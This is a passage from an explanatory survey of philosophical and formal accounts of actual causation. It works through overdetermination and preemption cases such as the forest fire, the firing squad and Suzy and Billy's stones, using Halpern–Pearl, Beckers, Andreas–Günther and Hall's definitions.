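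Woydt and colleagues worked through both versions of the forest fire. Under the disjunctive rule, the forest survives only if L (lightning) and M (match) are both 0, so intervening on either one alone fails to prevent the fire, while intervening on both succeeds. Testing the lightning as a cause while holding the match fixed also fails, because the match would have to be held at 0 and its actual value was 1. The algorithm therefore outputs one cause, the pair. Under the conjunctive rule, intervening on the lightning, the match or both prevents the fire. The algorithm discards the pair because it is not minimal, and outputs the lightning and the match as two separate causes.

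They also tested it on 390 randomly generated models, each with 3 to 15 variables joined by "and" and "or", with some inputs reversed. It was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search, though slower than programs that look for only one cause. With 16 variables it ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so for now it suits only small models.

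TrAC provably lists every cause and nothing else, but only relative to the definition and a fully specified model. Given the forest model with three extra variables, it would have to list the lightning, the match and "both" as separate causes. It cannot determine which model the lawyer and the prosecutor should use.

### Deleting an arrow

No definition of actual causation is generally accepted. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's definition remains the most influential, but other researchers keep proposing alternatives as counterexamples turn up, and some argue that we should accept several definitions.

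Beckers (2025) offers a rival account in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He objects to the usual method of adjusting a definition until it fits people's intuitions about examples. In his view, the purpose of statements about actual causes is to help us learn and communicate a causal model. We are rarely certain that our model is right, and the true one may have fewer connections than we think. He takes "the lightning caused the fire" to mean that the fire depends on the lightning in our model or in some permitted simplification of it.

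We simplify a model by deleting an arrow, which represents a direct influence of one variable on another. The remaining equation must then allow every value that the variable removed from it could have led to. Some equations therefore no longer fix a single result, which is why Beckers needs nondeterministic models. But when the remaining variables have their actual values, the simplified equation must still yield only what actually happened.

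Beckers illustrates the definition with the two rocks and does not work through the forest, but the steps carry over directly. Start from F = max(L, M) and delete the arrow from the match to the fire:

- if L = 1, the forest burned whether or not there was a match, so F = 1;
- if L = 0, the forest burned with a match and survived without one, so F may be 1 or 0.

The simplification is permitted because the lightning did strike, and for L = 1 the equation yields only a burnt forest. If we set L to 0, the forest might survive. The fire therefore depends on the lightning in the simplified model, so the lightning was a cause. If we delete the lightning's arrow instead, the match was a cause as well. Under the conjunctive rule, we can't delete either arrow, because one event alone doesn't determine whether the forest burns. We don't need to, since the fire already depends on each event in the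 full model. Like the 2001 and 2005 versions, Beckers's definition thus gives two causes in both structures and does not distinguish them.

Beckers's newer definition reaches that result without imagining that the arsonist stayed at home. The lightning counts as a cause because it was enough by itself to ensure that the forest burned. This is close to his 2021 definition, which, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), already treated a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Beckers says that the two definitions give almost identical results. The argument for the later one is new, but it will persuade only those who agree that the purpose of causal claims should decide what counts as a cause.

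The choice of variables matters here too. If we put "match only" back into the model, the match can affect the fire only through it. We can delete the arrow from "match only" to the fire, because the lightning alone determines that the forest burns, and the lightning then counts as a cause. We cannot delete the arrow from the lightning to the fire, because "match only" was 0, and that value alone does not determine whether the forest burned. With that arrow in place, the forest burns whatever the arsonist does, and the match is not a cause under Beckers's definition or any of Halpern and Pearl's three.

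## Two soldiers whose shots would each have killed

Two soldiers, Cole and Dunn, fire at a prisoner at the same moment. Both bullets reach his heart at the same instant, and either one alone would have killed him just as quickly. Let C be Cole's shot, D be Dunn's shot and E the prisoner's death. Then E = (C or D). This is the same equation as in the forest fire example, where either the lightning or the match would have burned the forest, and again neither event passes the but-for test.

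Real firing squads rely on this redundancy. According to *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), the soldiers fire together so that no single member can disrupt the execution and nobody can tell who fired the fatal shot. Researchers still disagree about what the causes are in such cases, and Halpern and Pearl's definitions give different results here, as they do for the fire. Philosophers have mostly approached the case by asking the broader question of what a cause must be if we are to use causes to explain a death and decide whom to blame for it. They have defended four views of the case: that neither shot is clearly a cause, that only the two shots together are a cause, that each shot is a cause, and that the cause is the fact that at least one soldier fired.

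### Neither shot is clearly a cause

In his 1973 paper, David Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if and only if a chain of actual events connects them and each event in the chain would not have occurred without the one before. Without Cole's shot, his bullet would not have flown, and without its flight it would not have entered the prisoner's heart. But the prisoner would have died even if that bullet had never reached him, because Dunn's would have killed him, so the chain does not extend to his death. The same is true of Dunn's shot, so neither shot is a cause of the death under Lewis's analysis.

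Lewis did not think this counted against the analysis. He thought symmetric cases were useless for testing theories because he had no firm opinion about them. We test a theory of causation against judgments that we trust more than the theory. If a theory implied that a lone gunman's bullet did not cause his victim's death, we would give up the theory. But if we have no such judgment about Cole and Dunn, their case cannot count against any theory, and we may accept the answer of whichever theory handles the clear cases best. In his 1986 postscripts to the paper, Lewis was sure only that the two events have equal claims: "Both or neither must count as causes."

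This defense works only if common sense is undecided. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* cites several philosophers who doubt that. James Woodward guessed that Lewis was wrong about common sense. L. A. Paul and Ned Hall thought it perfectly ordinary to call both events causes and "perfectly puzzling to say that neither are". Stephen Yablo agreed with Lewis that the case is undecidable, but he was still uneasy, because an outcome that is no miracle ought to have a cause. The defense doesn't answer his worry. We may be unsure whether Cole's shot was a cause, and unsure whether Dunn's was, yet be certain that something caused the prisoner's death, so a theory under which nothing did is wrong on that point.

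Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, explains the hesitation differently. He argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and that this allows new ways of thinking about symmetric overdetermination. On such a view, it could be settled that the soldiers' firing killed the prisoner even though there is no fact about whether Cole's shot did.

Lewis's later theories settle whether each shot was a cause. In the 1986 postscripts he proposed that an event can be a cause if it belongs to the kind of process in which the effect normally depends on it. If the sequence from Cole's pulling the trigger to the bullet's entering the heart were copied exactly in other places, most of the copies would involve no second soldier, so the death would depend on the shot. In Lewis's term, the actual death therefore "quasi-depends" on Cole's shot. Cole's shot is then a cause,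 and so is Dunn's, by the same reasoning.

### Only the two shots together

Another answer, which Schaffer (2003) calls collectivism in *Overdetermining Causes*, is that the cause is a single larger event made up of both shots, and that neither shot is a cause by itself. Schaffer counts Mackie and Lewis (1986) as collectivists, even though Lewis's notion of quasi-dependence supports treating each shot as a cause.

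The philosopher D. H. Mellor offered a reason for collectivism. We use causes to predict events, to explain them and to bring them about, and in his view an event can serve these purposes only if it makes the effect more likely. Given Dunn's shot, the prisoner's death was already certain, so Cole's shot could not make it more likely, and the same is true of Dunn's shot given Cole's. Together, the shots raised the chance of death from almost nothing to certainty, so only the pair can serve the purposes of a cause.

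Yablo found the pair too demanding. If Dunn's rifle had jammed, the two shots would not both have occurred, but the prisoner would still have died. The death depends on the pair only if we remove both shots at once, as in Halpern's 2015 version. A collectivist can adopt that rule, but must then read "without the pair" as "without either shot".

Andreas and Günther raise a more practical worry. If only the two shots together caused the death, Cole could truthfully tell a court that his own shot made no difference and in that sense did not cause it, and Dunn could say the same. If they had planned the killing together, we could blame them jointly. But if they had never met and happened to fire at the same moment, then on this view neither soldier would have caused the death, even though each fired a shot that was enough to kill.

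### Each shot by itself

Schaffer defends individualism, the view that each event is a cause in its own right. He mostly discusses two vandals whose rocks shatter a window at the same instant.

Schaffer starts where Mellor does, with our uses for causes, and draws the opposite conclusion. Someone who knows only that one vandal has thrown a rock hard and straight can predict that the window will break. The throw also explains why the window broke. If the vandal had thrown the rock faster, the window would have broken sooner. And a judge would not be swayed if he said he didn't do it. Schaffer thinks that an event we can use in all these ways should clearly count as a cause.

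Of these uses, prediction is weak evidence, because someone who knew only that a reliable backup gunman stood ready could also predict a death that the backup did not cause. Control works in only one direction. Cole could have hastened the death by firing earlier, but he could not have delayed it by firing later, since Dunn's bullet would have arrived on time. Blame is the most persuasive. Schaffer suspects that a collectivist could convict each vandal only of attempted vandalism, and most of us would blame each of them for the broken window. Even so, we might be blaming each vandal for doing enough to break it rather than for breaking it.

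Schaffer answers Mellor by changing the example of the vandals. One vandal has a weak arm but is determined to throw, while the other could throw hard but is easily put off. When the weak-armed vandal throws, the other doesn't, so the window is less likely to break than if the weak-armed vandal had done nothing. If his rock still breaks it, his throw was clearly a cause. Causes therefore need not raise the chance of their effects, and Mellor cannot rule out Cole's shot as a cause merely because it did not.

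Louis Loeb concluded in 1974 that we need two concepts of cause, based on two kinds of case. In the first, a man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to him. He does remember the name, although the whisper would have put it in his mind anyway. If remembering something requires that our earlier knowledge cause our present knowledge, then one of two redundant causes must be able to count as a cause by itself. In the second, two assassins shoot one victim, and Loeb found it unclear whether either killed him. Schaffer replies that the judgment about memory is clear, while an unclear judgment about the assassins is as compatible with individualism as with collectivism. The exchange slightly favors Schaffer, though it would not persuade someone who firmly believes that neither assassin killed the victim.

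Schaffer next argues that an unbroken process leads from each throw, through the flight of the rock, to the breaking of the window. Such a connection does not always make something a cause. If one person paints a rock purple and another throws it, a process leads from the painting to the broken window, but the painting did not break it. Schaffer goes through four kinds of exception and argues that neither vandal's throw falls under any of them. A collectivist can answer that dependence is an equally good guide to causation, and that the breaking of the window depends on neither throw. Schaffer replies that we already know dependence is unreliable when there is a spare cause, because an event that cuts off a backup is a cause even though the effect would have occurred without it. He admits that his argument is a program and not a proof, since nobody has a final account of those cases.

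He then asks collectivists what one rock does. If it does nothing, two rocks together have a power that neither has alone, which is hard to believe. If instead each rock causes part of the shattering by contributing its share of the force, that share was enough to break the window, so it is hard to see why the throw is not a cause of the breaking. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks of causes as exerting forces. It is weaker against someone who thinks of causes as making a difference, because two rocks can together make a difference that neither makes alone, without any additional force.

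The last argument concerns language. We tend to think of nine causes when we hear about nine riflemen, but of one when we hear about a firing squad. Schaffer can explain the second reaction, since people often mention one cause and leave out the others, and once the squad is the topic, bringing up a single rifleman seems to change the subject. He thinks collectivists have no comparable explanation of the first reaction. Mellor had suggested that we mistake each event for a cause because it is sufficient for the effect and would have caused it if the other had been absent. But the same is true of a backup that never took effect, and nobody mistakes that for a cause. Of the four arguments, this one most weakens Lewis's reason for setting such cases aside, because it explains why our opinions waver without conceding that we have none.

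### The fact that at least one soldier fired

If facts can be causes, the but-for test does yield a cause of the prisoner's death, namely the fact that at least one soldier fired. If neither had fired, the prisoner would have lived. Yablo's objection to the pair does not apply to this fact, because at least one soldier would still have fired if Dunn's rifle had jammed.

Disjunctive causes look strange, as Sartorio (2006) acknowledges in *Disjunctive Causes* before defending them. Events happen in particular places, and it is unclear where "Cole fired or Dunn fired" would have happened. The cause could instead be a fact, which needs no location, but this also raises doubts. Suppose someone shoots red paint from one gun and blue paint from another at a neighbor's white wall, and the neighbor calls the police, as he would have done whatever the color. It sounds odd to explain his call by the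 fact that somebody fired red or blue paint.

Sartorio argues for such causes with a railway example. A train is heading for a person tied to the track. The line divides into two tracks that rejoin before reaching the person. Flipper throws a switch that sends the train down the left track. The right track is broken, but Reconnecter repairs it before the train would have got there. The train kills the person.

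Flipper sent the train down the left track, and it killed the person. Without Flipper, it would have taken the other track, which Reconnecter had repaired, and killed him. Without Reconnecter, it would still have taken the left track and killed him. Sartorio argues that neither act was a cause, because each kept the other from being one. If Flipper had acted alone, his act would have been a cause, since the other track was broken, and the same is true of Reconnecter's act if he had acted alone. The person died because at least one of them acted. Halpern and Pearl had ruled out "A or B" as a cause when all the relevant facts are known, as they are here.

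Günther, in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, turned this idea into a formal definition by amending Halpern and Pearl's. He had to say what it means to set "C or D" in a model, since there is no single way to make it true. His answer is to try every way. His equation for the train has the same form as the soldiers', so the steps carry over:

1. Both soldiers fired and the prisoner died.
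2. Set both shots to 0, and the prisoner lives.
3. Make "C or D" true in each possible way (both fire, only Cole fires, only Dunn fires), and the prisoner dies every time.
4. Check that the cause contains no needless detail. "Cole fired" fails, because the less specific "Cole fired or Dunn fired" also passes the other steps. That disjunction is the cause, and neither shot is.

Halpern's 2015 version also gives a single cause that involves both soldiers, but it is "C and D", with each shot as a part.

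The two cases share an equation, but it leaves out a difference between them. Reconnecter's track never carried the train, so it is natural to deny that his repair killed anyone, whereas Dunn's bullet did reach the prisoner's heart. Someone can therefore accept Sartorio's verdict about the train and still hold that each soldier's shot was a cause, as long as the model includes more than who acted and who died. Günther has moved away from disjunctive causes. With Andreas, he now asks what a disjunctive event could be, and where and when it would take place.

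### A death by two bullets

The but-for test can be kept without pairs or disjunctions. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that genuine overdetermination never happens, and that it seems to happen only because we describe the effect too loosely. The prisoner died with two bullets in his heart, and that particular death would not have occurred with only one.

| Who fires | The prisoner dies | The prisoner dies from two bullets |
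|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes |
| Cole only | yes | no |
| Dunn only | yes | no |
| Neither | no | no |

The last column shows a conjunctive case. If E is a death from two bullets, then E = (C and D), and each shot is a but-for cause.

With this method, far too many things become causes, as in Lewis's example of the poisoned diner. Schaffer adds the example of a hound baying in the distance, whose sound presumably makes some tiny difference to exactly how a murder victim dies. By this method the hound helped to cause the death, and so did every other event whose physical influence had time to reach the victim.

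We could stop at a middling level of detail, at which the number of bullets matters but the hound does not. The only obvious justification for that level is that it gives the answer we want. It also changes the question, because "Cole and Dunn both fired" explains why the prisoner has two wounds, while his widow wants to know why he is dead.

In some cases there is no finer difference to find. Sarmiento and colleagues replace the rifles with an electric chair wired to two switches in parallel, so that current flows if either switch is closed. Closing both sends practically the same current through the prisoner as closing one. In Schaffer's fairy-tale example, two wizards cast spells at once, and a prince turns into a frog at midnight. We understand the story without supposing that two spells make a different sort of frog from one.

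### Redundancy in every action

Jaegwon Kim accepted that overdetermination is possible but thought it extremely rare, because two rocks would hit a window at the same instant only through a conspiracy or a remarkable coincidence. Schaffer points out that a single big rock is enough for overdetermination. If it flies north and hits a window, its eastern and western halves are each enough to break the glass, and the forces that hold the rock together explain why they arrive at the same time. Mackie had noticed the same thing about a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut with more force than needed. Engineers create such redundancy on purpose, for example by supporting a roof with ten columns although any five would hold it up.

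A dispute about mind and brain turns partly on how widespread redundancy can be. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass. Her arm's movement seems to have a sufficient physical cause in her brain. If her thirst is distinct from that brain state and also causes the movement, the movement has two sufficient causes, and so does every deliberate action. Kim found this incredible. His exclusion argument concludes that a mental state must either be identical with a physical one or have no physical effects of its own. Schaffer replies that a law could bind the thirst and the brain state together, like the halves of the rock, so that no coincidence is needed. Karen Bennett (2003) denied that the case is like the soldiers'. She proposed that two events genuinely overdetermine an effect only if it would have occurred had the first happened without the second, and also had the second happened without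 the first, where neither claim is true merely because it supposes something impossible. Cole's and Dunn's shots pass this test. The thirst and the brain state fail it if the brain state guarantees the thirst, because the brain state could not then have occurred without the thirst. Kim's defenders can answer that the redundancy is still there, though of an unusual kind, and that we still don't know what the thirst contributes. *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025) gives counterexamples to several popular views of which relations between causes make redundancy harmless, and argues that what matters is how the causes are connected.

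### Adding a shot to an open model

Andreas and Günther agree with Schaffer that each shot is a cause, but they reach that answer without supposing that anyone held his fire. In *Factual Difference-Making*, a paper of 2025, they first remove facts from the model until it is open whether the suspected cause and the effect occurred. Then they add the cause and see whether the effect follows. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, works through the definition for E = (C or D). For Cole's shot, the steps are:

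1. List what happened: C, D and E. Keep the equation, because it governs an event that depends on C.
2. Remove facts until those that remain, together with the equation, settle neither C nor E. Remove no more than necessary. C and E have to go. D has to go as well, since Dunn's shot guarantees the death. Nothing is left on the list.
3. Add C. By the equation, E follows.
4. Check the removed facts that lie neither upstream nor downstream of C. Each must be a departure from what is normal. The only one is Dunn's shot, and Andreas and Günther treat an event as a departure and its absence as normal unless they have reason to do otherwise.

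Cole's shot is therefore a cause, and by the same steps with the names exchanged, so is Dunn's. Suppose instead that it took both bullets to kill the prisoner, so that E = (C and D). We could then keep D on the list, because Dunn's shot alone would not settle whether the prisoner died. Adding C would again give E. So each shot is a cause in both structures.

Andreas and Günther present this as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. They think such accounts get redundant causes wrong by starting from what would have happened without the cause, and they suggest that perhaps we should stop thinking of causes in that way.

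### The same account in counterfactual form

Beckers proves that their definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one that differs only in the second step. We suppose that Cole did not fire, instead of leaving open whether he did, and remove facts until the remaining facts no longer guarantee the death. As before, this means removing Dunn's shot. We then put Cole's shot back, and the death follows.

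Beckers proves that the two versions always agree by showing that they let us keep the same facts. Let K be any list of facts that includes everything we relied on in step 3. Then K guarantees E exactly when K together with "Cole did not fire" guarantees E. If K guarantees E, then K together with "Cole did not fire" does too, since adding a premise never destroys a conclusion. Conversely, suppose that K together with "Cole did not fire" guarantees E. By step 3, K together with "Cole fired" guarantees E too. Cole either fired or he didn't, so K guarantees E by itself.

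The proof needs two further points. First, Andreas and Günther require a list that leaves both C and E open, not merely one that fails to guarantee E. Any list that does not guarantee E meets this requirement. It contains only true statements, so it cannot imply that either event failed to occur, and it cannot imply C, because E would then follow by step 3. Second, we can ignore any equation that determines C itself. Ackermans (2025) had already proved this in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, and also proved that the definition is equivalent to a different, only partly counterfactual theory.

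Beckers also shows that the 2025 definition is equivalent to one that Andreas and Günther published in 2024 as a regularity theory, in the tradition of Mackie's minimal sufficient sets. Their factual account, that regularity theory and Beckers's counterfactual account are therefore equivalent and give the same result for every example. Most of Andreas and Günther's case against counterfactual accounts consists of examples, and these cannot favor their account over Beckers's.

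They could reply that two definitions may agree about every case and still differ over what makes something a cause. Beckers grants this in general but says they have yet to explain what the difference is here and why it should matter. Ackermans thinks the definition can't settle the question, because we can read the equations either as regularities or as statements about what would happen under other conditions. He adds a practical reason to prefer the counterfactual wording, which is that people find it easy to imagine that Cole did not fire but very hard to imagine a shot that neither occurs nor fails to occur.

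The but-for test still fails despite the equivalence. In Beckers's version we suppose that Cole held his fire and also drop Dunn's shot from the facts, whereas under the but-for test we keep it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let us suppose that Dunn did not fire. Either way, each shot is a cause because we may disregard the other, and a collectivist denies that we may, whether we take Cole's shot away or add it.

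The condition about normal events is a problem for Andreas and Günther because it leads to different verdicts on cases with the same structure. Beckers imagines a trainee surgeon who removes a bullet and saves a patient while her supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The supervisor's job requires him to be ready, so we may not remove his readiness from the facts, and under the 2025 definition the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. But if a trainee assassin shoots someone while her supervisor stands ready to shoot instead, her shot is a cause of the death, because the supervisor's intention breaks a moral rule. The same objection applies to a firing squad, whose members have orders to shoot. If firing is the normal thing for Dunn to do, we may not remove his shot, and Cole's is no longer a cause of the prisoner's death.

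## Two stones thrown at one bottle

Suzy and Billy, who never miss, both throw stones at a bottle, but Suzy throws a split second earlier. Her stone shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. The example comes from Ned Hall's 2004 paper *Two Concepts of Causation*. Almost everyone says that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Since this is not one of the undecided cases that Lewis set aside, a theory of causation has to get it right.

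Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The obvious rule is that the bottle shatters if either of them throws, so BS = max(ST, BT). This equation has the same form as the one for the disjunctive forest fire, and every variable is again 1. A definition that uses only the equation and the actual values must therefore treat Suzy's throw like the lightning and Billy's like the match. It cannot single out Suzy's throw as the cause, because the equation stays the same if we swap the two throws.

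A disjunctive rule alone covers both symmetric overdetermination and preemption. To tell them apart, we need to know what happened between the throws and the shattering.

### Who hits the bottle

Halpern and Pearl add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's stone hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's stone hits it while it is still intact. There are now three equations:

- SH = ST;
- BH = BT and not SH;
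- BS = SH or BH.

The second equation breaks the symmetry, because Billy's stone hits only if Suzy's doesn't. Here is what happens under various changes:

| | What happened | Set ST to 0 | Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | Set BT to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws (ST) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy throws (BT) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suzy's stone hits (SH) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy's stone hits (BH) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
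| Bottle shatters (BS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw still fails the but-for test, as the second column of numbers shows. But Billy's stone missed, so Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold BH at its actual value, 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle whether or not he throws, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

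The 2001 and 2005 versions give the same result in more steps. Suzy's throw passes if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. For Billy's throw to matter, the contingency must set ST or SH to 0, so that Suzy's stone doesn't hit, and must leave BH free to respond to his throw. The further check then lets us return BH to its actual value, 0, so neither stone hits and the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Every contingency in which his throw would matter fails in this way.

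Woydt and colleagues use the bottle as the main example for their algorithm. It finds four pairs of variables that can be set to save the bottle, each with one variable from Suzy's side and one from Billy's. In two of the pairs, Billy's variable is whether he hits the bottle. We can hold it at its actual value, a miss, and change only Suzy's variable, so her throw and her hit are each a cause alone. The other two pairs include Billy's throw, and they are not causes because each contains one of Suzy's causes and is therefore not minimal.

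Halpern and Pearl worried that such variables come close to containing the answer. This is less serious here than for the variable "match only", because a slow-motion film would show which stone hit the bottle. Halpern adds that the equations need not fix the order in advance. We can let the circumstances determine who hits first, or use a separate variable for the state of the bottle at each moment, and the analysis gives the same result.

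### When the stones land together

Suppose Billy throws slightly earlier, so that both stones strike at the same instant. Suzy's stone no longer keeps Billy's from hitting, so the second equation becomes BH = BT, and both hits now have the value 1. If we remove either throw and hold the other stone's hit at its actual value, the bottle still shatters. The verdicts are therefore the same as for the disjunctive fire: the two throws are a cause only as a pair under the 2015 version, while each is a cause under the earlier versions.

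According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's 2001 definition connects a cause to its effect by an "active route", a path along which the effect depends on the cause while variables off the path keep their actual values. The route from Suzy's throw through her hit to the shattering is active when she hits first. Neither thrower's route is active when the stones land together, so Hitchcock added a weaker kind of route, for which variables off the path may take values they did not actually have.

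Billy's change of status is easy to accept, since his stone now hits the bottle. Suzy's is harder to accept because her throw and her stone's flight are exactly as before. Under the 2015 version, her throw goes from being a cause to being part of one because Billy threw sooner. This is less troubling if we follow Halpern's suggestion and read "part of a cause" as "cause". Still, someone who thinks that what Suzy caused cannot depend on Billy's timing has a reason to prefer the earlier versions.

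### Backups that fail early and late

Lewis had an answer for some cases with a backup. Recall the second assassin, who aims at the dictator but holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The death does not depend on her shot, because he would have fired if she had not. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, looked for an event in between that would complete a chain. Her bullet in mid-flight is such an event:

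1. The bullet's flight depends on her shot.
2. The death depends on the bullet's flight. By then the second assassin has already decided not to fire, so if the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the dictator would have lived.

Each step is a case of dependence, so her shot is a cause of the death. In evaluating the second step, we remove the bullet but leave her shot in place. Lewis excluded the backward reasoning that without a bullet in the air she could not have fired, and that the second assassin would then have done so. No similar chain leads from the second assassin's taking aim to the death, so he is not a cause.

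The same method fails for the bottle. Suzy's stone being in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on her stone being in mid-flight, because Billy's stone is also on its way and nothing has stopped it. Choosing a later moment doesn't help, because until the bottle shatters, Billy's stone would still hit it if Suzy's did not.

Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, called the two kinds of case early and late preemption. In early preemption, something cuts off the backup process before the main process is complete, while in ordinary late preemption only the effect itself cuts off the backup. The assassin story becomes a case of late preemption if the second assassin holds his fire only when he sees the dictator fall. The death then no longer depends on the bullet in mid-flight, which breaks the chain of dependence that Lewis's account requires.

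In a causal model, the two cases differ in where the arrow to the backup starts. The first assassin's shot stops the second from firing, before her own bullet's flight. Suzy's hit, the last event before the shattering, stops Billy's stone from hitting. The 2015 version handles both cases the same way, because it lets us hold the backup's failure fixed whenever it happened.

Lewis admitted that he had ignored late preemption for years because he thought he could solve it easily by describing the effect so finely that a slightly later shattering would be a different event. He later decided this was a bad solution because it makes too many things causes. It also fails on a variation that Hall credits to Stephen Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" that has a computer and an engine and is programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is perfect,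 so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw still shatters the bottle, even though the shattering would have been the same in every detail without it.

Lewis's 1986 proposal, quasi-dependence, does better because in most copies of the process that starts with Suzy's throw, nobody else is throwing. But Schaffer found another kind of preemption that quasi-dependence has trouble with. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey whoever has the higher rank. The sergeant's order seems to reach them just as it would if he were alone, so the advance quasi-depends on it, even though they are obeying the major.

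In 2000 Lewis replaced the theory with one based on influence, in which changing how or when the cause occurs would change how or when the effect occurs. If Suzy had thrown a lighter stone, the bottle would have shattered differently, while small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. But the shattering would also have been different if Billy had thrown early enough for his stone to hit first. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, but he has no clear measure of how large is too large. The Smart Rock is also a problem for this theory, since it would cancel the effect of any change in Suzy's throw.

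### Production and dependence

Hall thought that the repairs kept failing because people were looking for one relation where there are two. The attempts to rescue counterfactual theories from preemption rely on three principles:

- transitivity: a cause of a cause is a cause;
- locality: an unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect;
- intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on the process and the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.

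Counterfactual theories also need a fourth principle, that passing the but-for test is enough to make an event a cause. Hall uses another story about Suzy and Billy to argue that this principle conflicts with each of the other three.

Suzy, now grown up, is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down, and the bombing goes ahead. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. By the fourth principle, his shot was a cause of the bombing. But the fight took place hundreds of miles from Suzy and had no physical effect on her, which conflicts with locality. If the enemy's base had been about to order its pilot home, the same fight would have made no difference to the bombing, which conflicts with intrinsicness. The enemy pilot would not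 have been in the air if his alarm clock had not rung that morning, so Billy's shot depends on the alarm clock, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot. By transitivity, the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing, which is absurd.

Hall keeps all four principles by assigning them to two concepts. "Dependence" is what the but-for test detects. "Production" is the relation we have in mind when we say that one event brings about another, and it obeys the first three principles. He is more confident of the distinction than of his analysis of production, which runs roughly as follows:

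1. A set of events at one time is sufficient for an effect if the effect would still have occurred had those been the only events at that time. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient.
2. In a simple case, there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at each moment leading up to the effect, and tracing the effect back through intermediate events gives the same sets. The members of these sets are its producers.
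3. In a more complicated case, an event is a producer if it belongs to a process that matches the process in some simple case, which serves as a "blueprint".
4. A producer of a producer is a producer.

Just after the two throws, there are two minimally sufficient sets for the shattering, one for each stone, so the case is not simple. But in a world where only Suzy throws, there is a simple process from her throw to the shattering, and the actual events match it, so her throw is a producer. In a world where only Billy throws, the process includes his stone hitting the bottle. No actual event matches that hit, so his throw is not a producer. When the stones land together, the actual events match both processes, so both throws are producers.

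If we treat the wood and the air as background, the lightning and the match together form the only minimally sufficient set for the forest fire under the conjunctive rule. Each helps produce the fire, and the fire depends on each.

| Case | What produced the outcome | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's stone arrives first | Suzy's throw | neither throw |
| The stones land together | both throws | neither throw alone |
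| The fire needs both sources | the lightning and the match | the lightning and the match |
| Billy shoots down the enemy | not Billy's shot | Billy's shot |

Production thus gives the answer most people want for the bottle, and whether Suzy counts as a cause does not depend on Billy's timing. The weak point is the word "match". Billy's stone exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so the path of her stone is never quite what it would be without Billy. Two stones landing at once may also break the bottle more violently than one. Hall accepts an imperfect match, but he doesn't say here how imperfect it may be.

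The result for the conjunctive fire depends on details that the equation omits. Suppose sprinklers would have put out the fire that the lightning started, but the match burned through the cable to their pump. The forest still burns only if there is both lightning and a match, so F = min(L, M) is still correct. But now the match only stopped something that would have stopped the fire, as Billy's shot did for the bombing. Hall discusses a similar case in which what looks like a single device contains such a mechanism. He concludes that whether an input is a producer can depend on how much detail we use to describe the events.

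### Absences and prevention

Production cannot account for causes that are absences. In Mill's example, an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, but no process connected his absence to the surprise. Hall's definition excludes absences because the sets in step 1 contain only events.

An event also cannot produce an absence. Hall assumes that if nothing at all were happening, nothing would ever happen. The empty set of events is therefore sufficient for any absence, so no non-empty set is minimally sufficient. When a goalkeeper stops a shot, her save does not produce the absence of a goal. For Hall, what we call causing or preventing in these cases is dependence. If she had not saved the shot, there would have been a goal.

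If dependence is enough for causation, however, too many absences count as causes. Suppose a gardener fails to water the flowers while their owner is away, and they die. They would have lived if he had watered them, but they would also have lived if the Queen had, and few people would say that she helped to kill them. Hall likewise notes that his typing depends on no meteorite having hit his house, and he leaves open which absences should count.

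Some philosophers would drop dependence and count only production as causation. Hall grants that production seems more central. People readily say that Suzy broke the bottle, but in his informal polls they disagreed about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing. He replies that dependence matters when we decide what to do. Suppose you want only for your team to win, and it will certainly win if you sit out but probably lose if you play. You should sit out, even though you would help to produce the victory if you played and the team won.

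It is less clear that we need two concepts of causation. Halpern's 2015 definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering and, because it includes every but-for cause, Billy's shot as a cause of the bombing. By Hall's own argument, any definition that counts both as causes must give up transitivity, locality and intrinsicness as general principles. That is a real drawback, but people who care mainly about verdicts on cases may prefer to accept it.

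One kind of case fits neither of Hall's concepts. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot did not produce it, yet many of us would still give him some credit. Hall tentatively suggests that we are holding fixed that the second escort did not fire, which the 2015 version allows. But if the backup is a shield that makes Suzy's plane invulnerable, we are much less inclined to credit Billy. Under the 2015 version, the verdict in this case depends on which variables the model includes. If it has a variable for whether the shield deflects a missile, we can hold that variable at its actual value, 0, and Billy's shot is a cause. If it includes only whether the plane has a shield, his shot is just part of a cause.

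## Two fires that merge and burn a house

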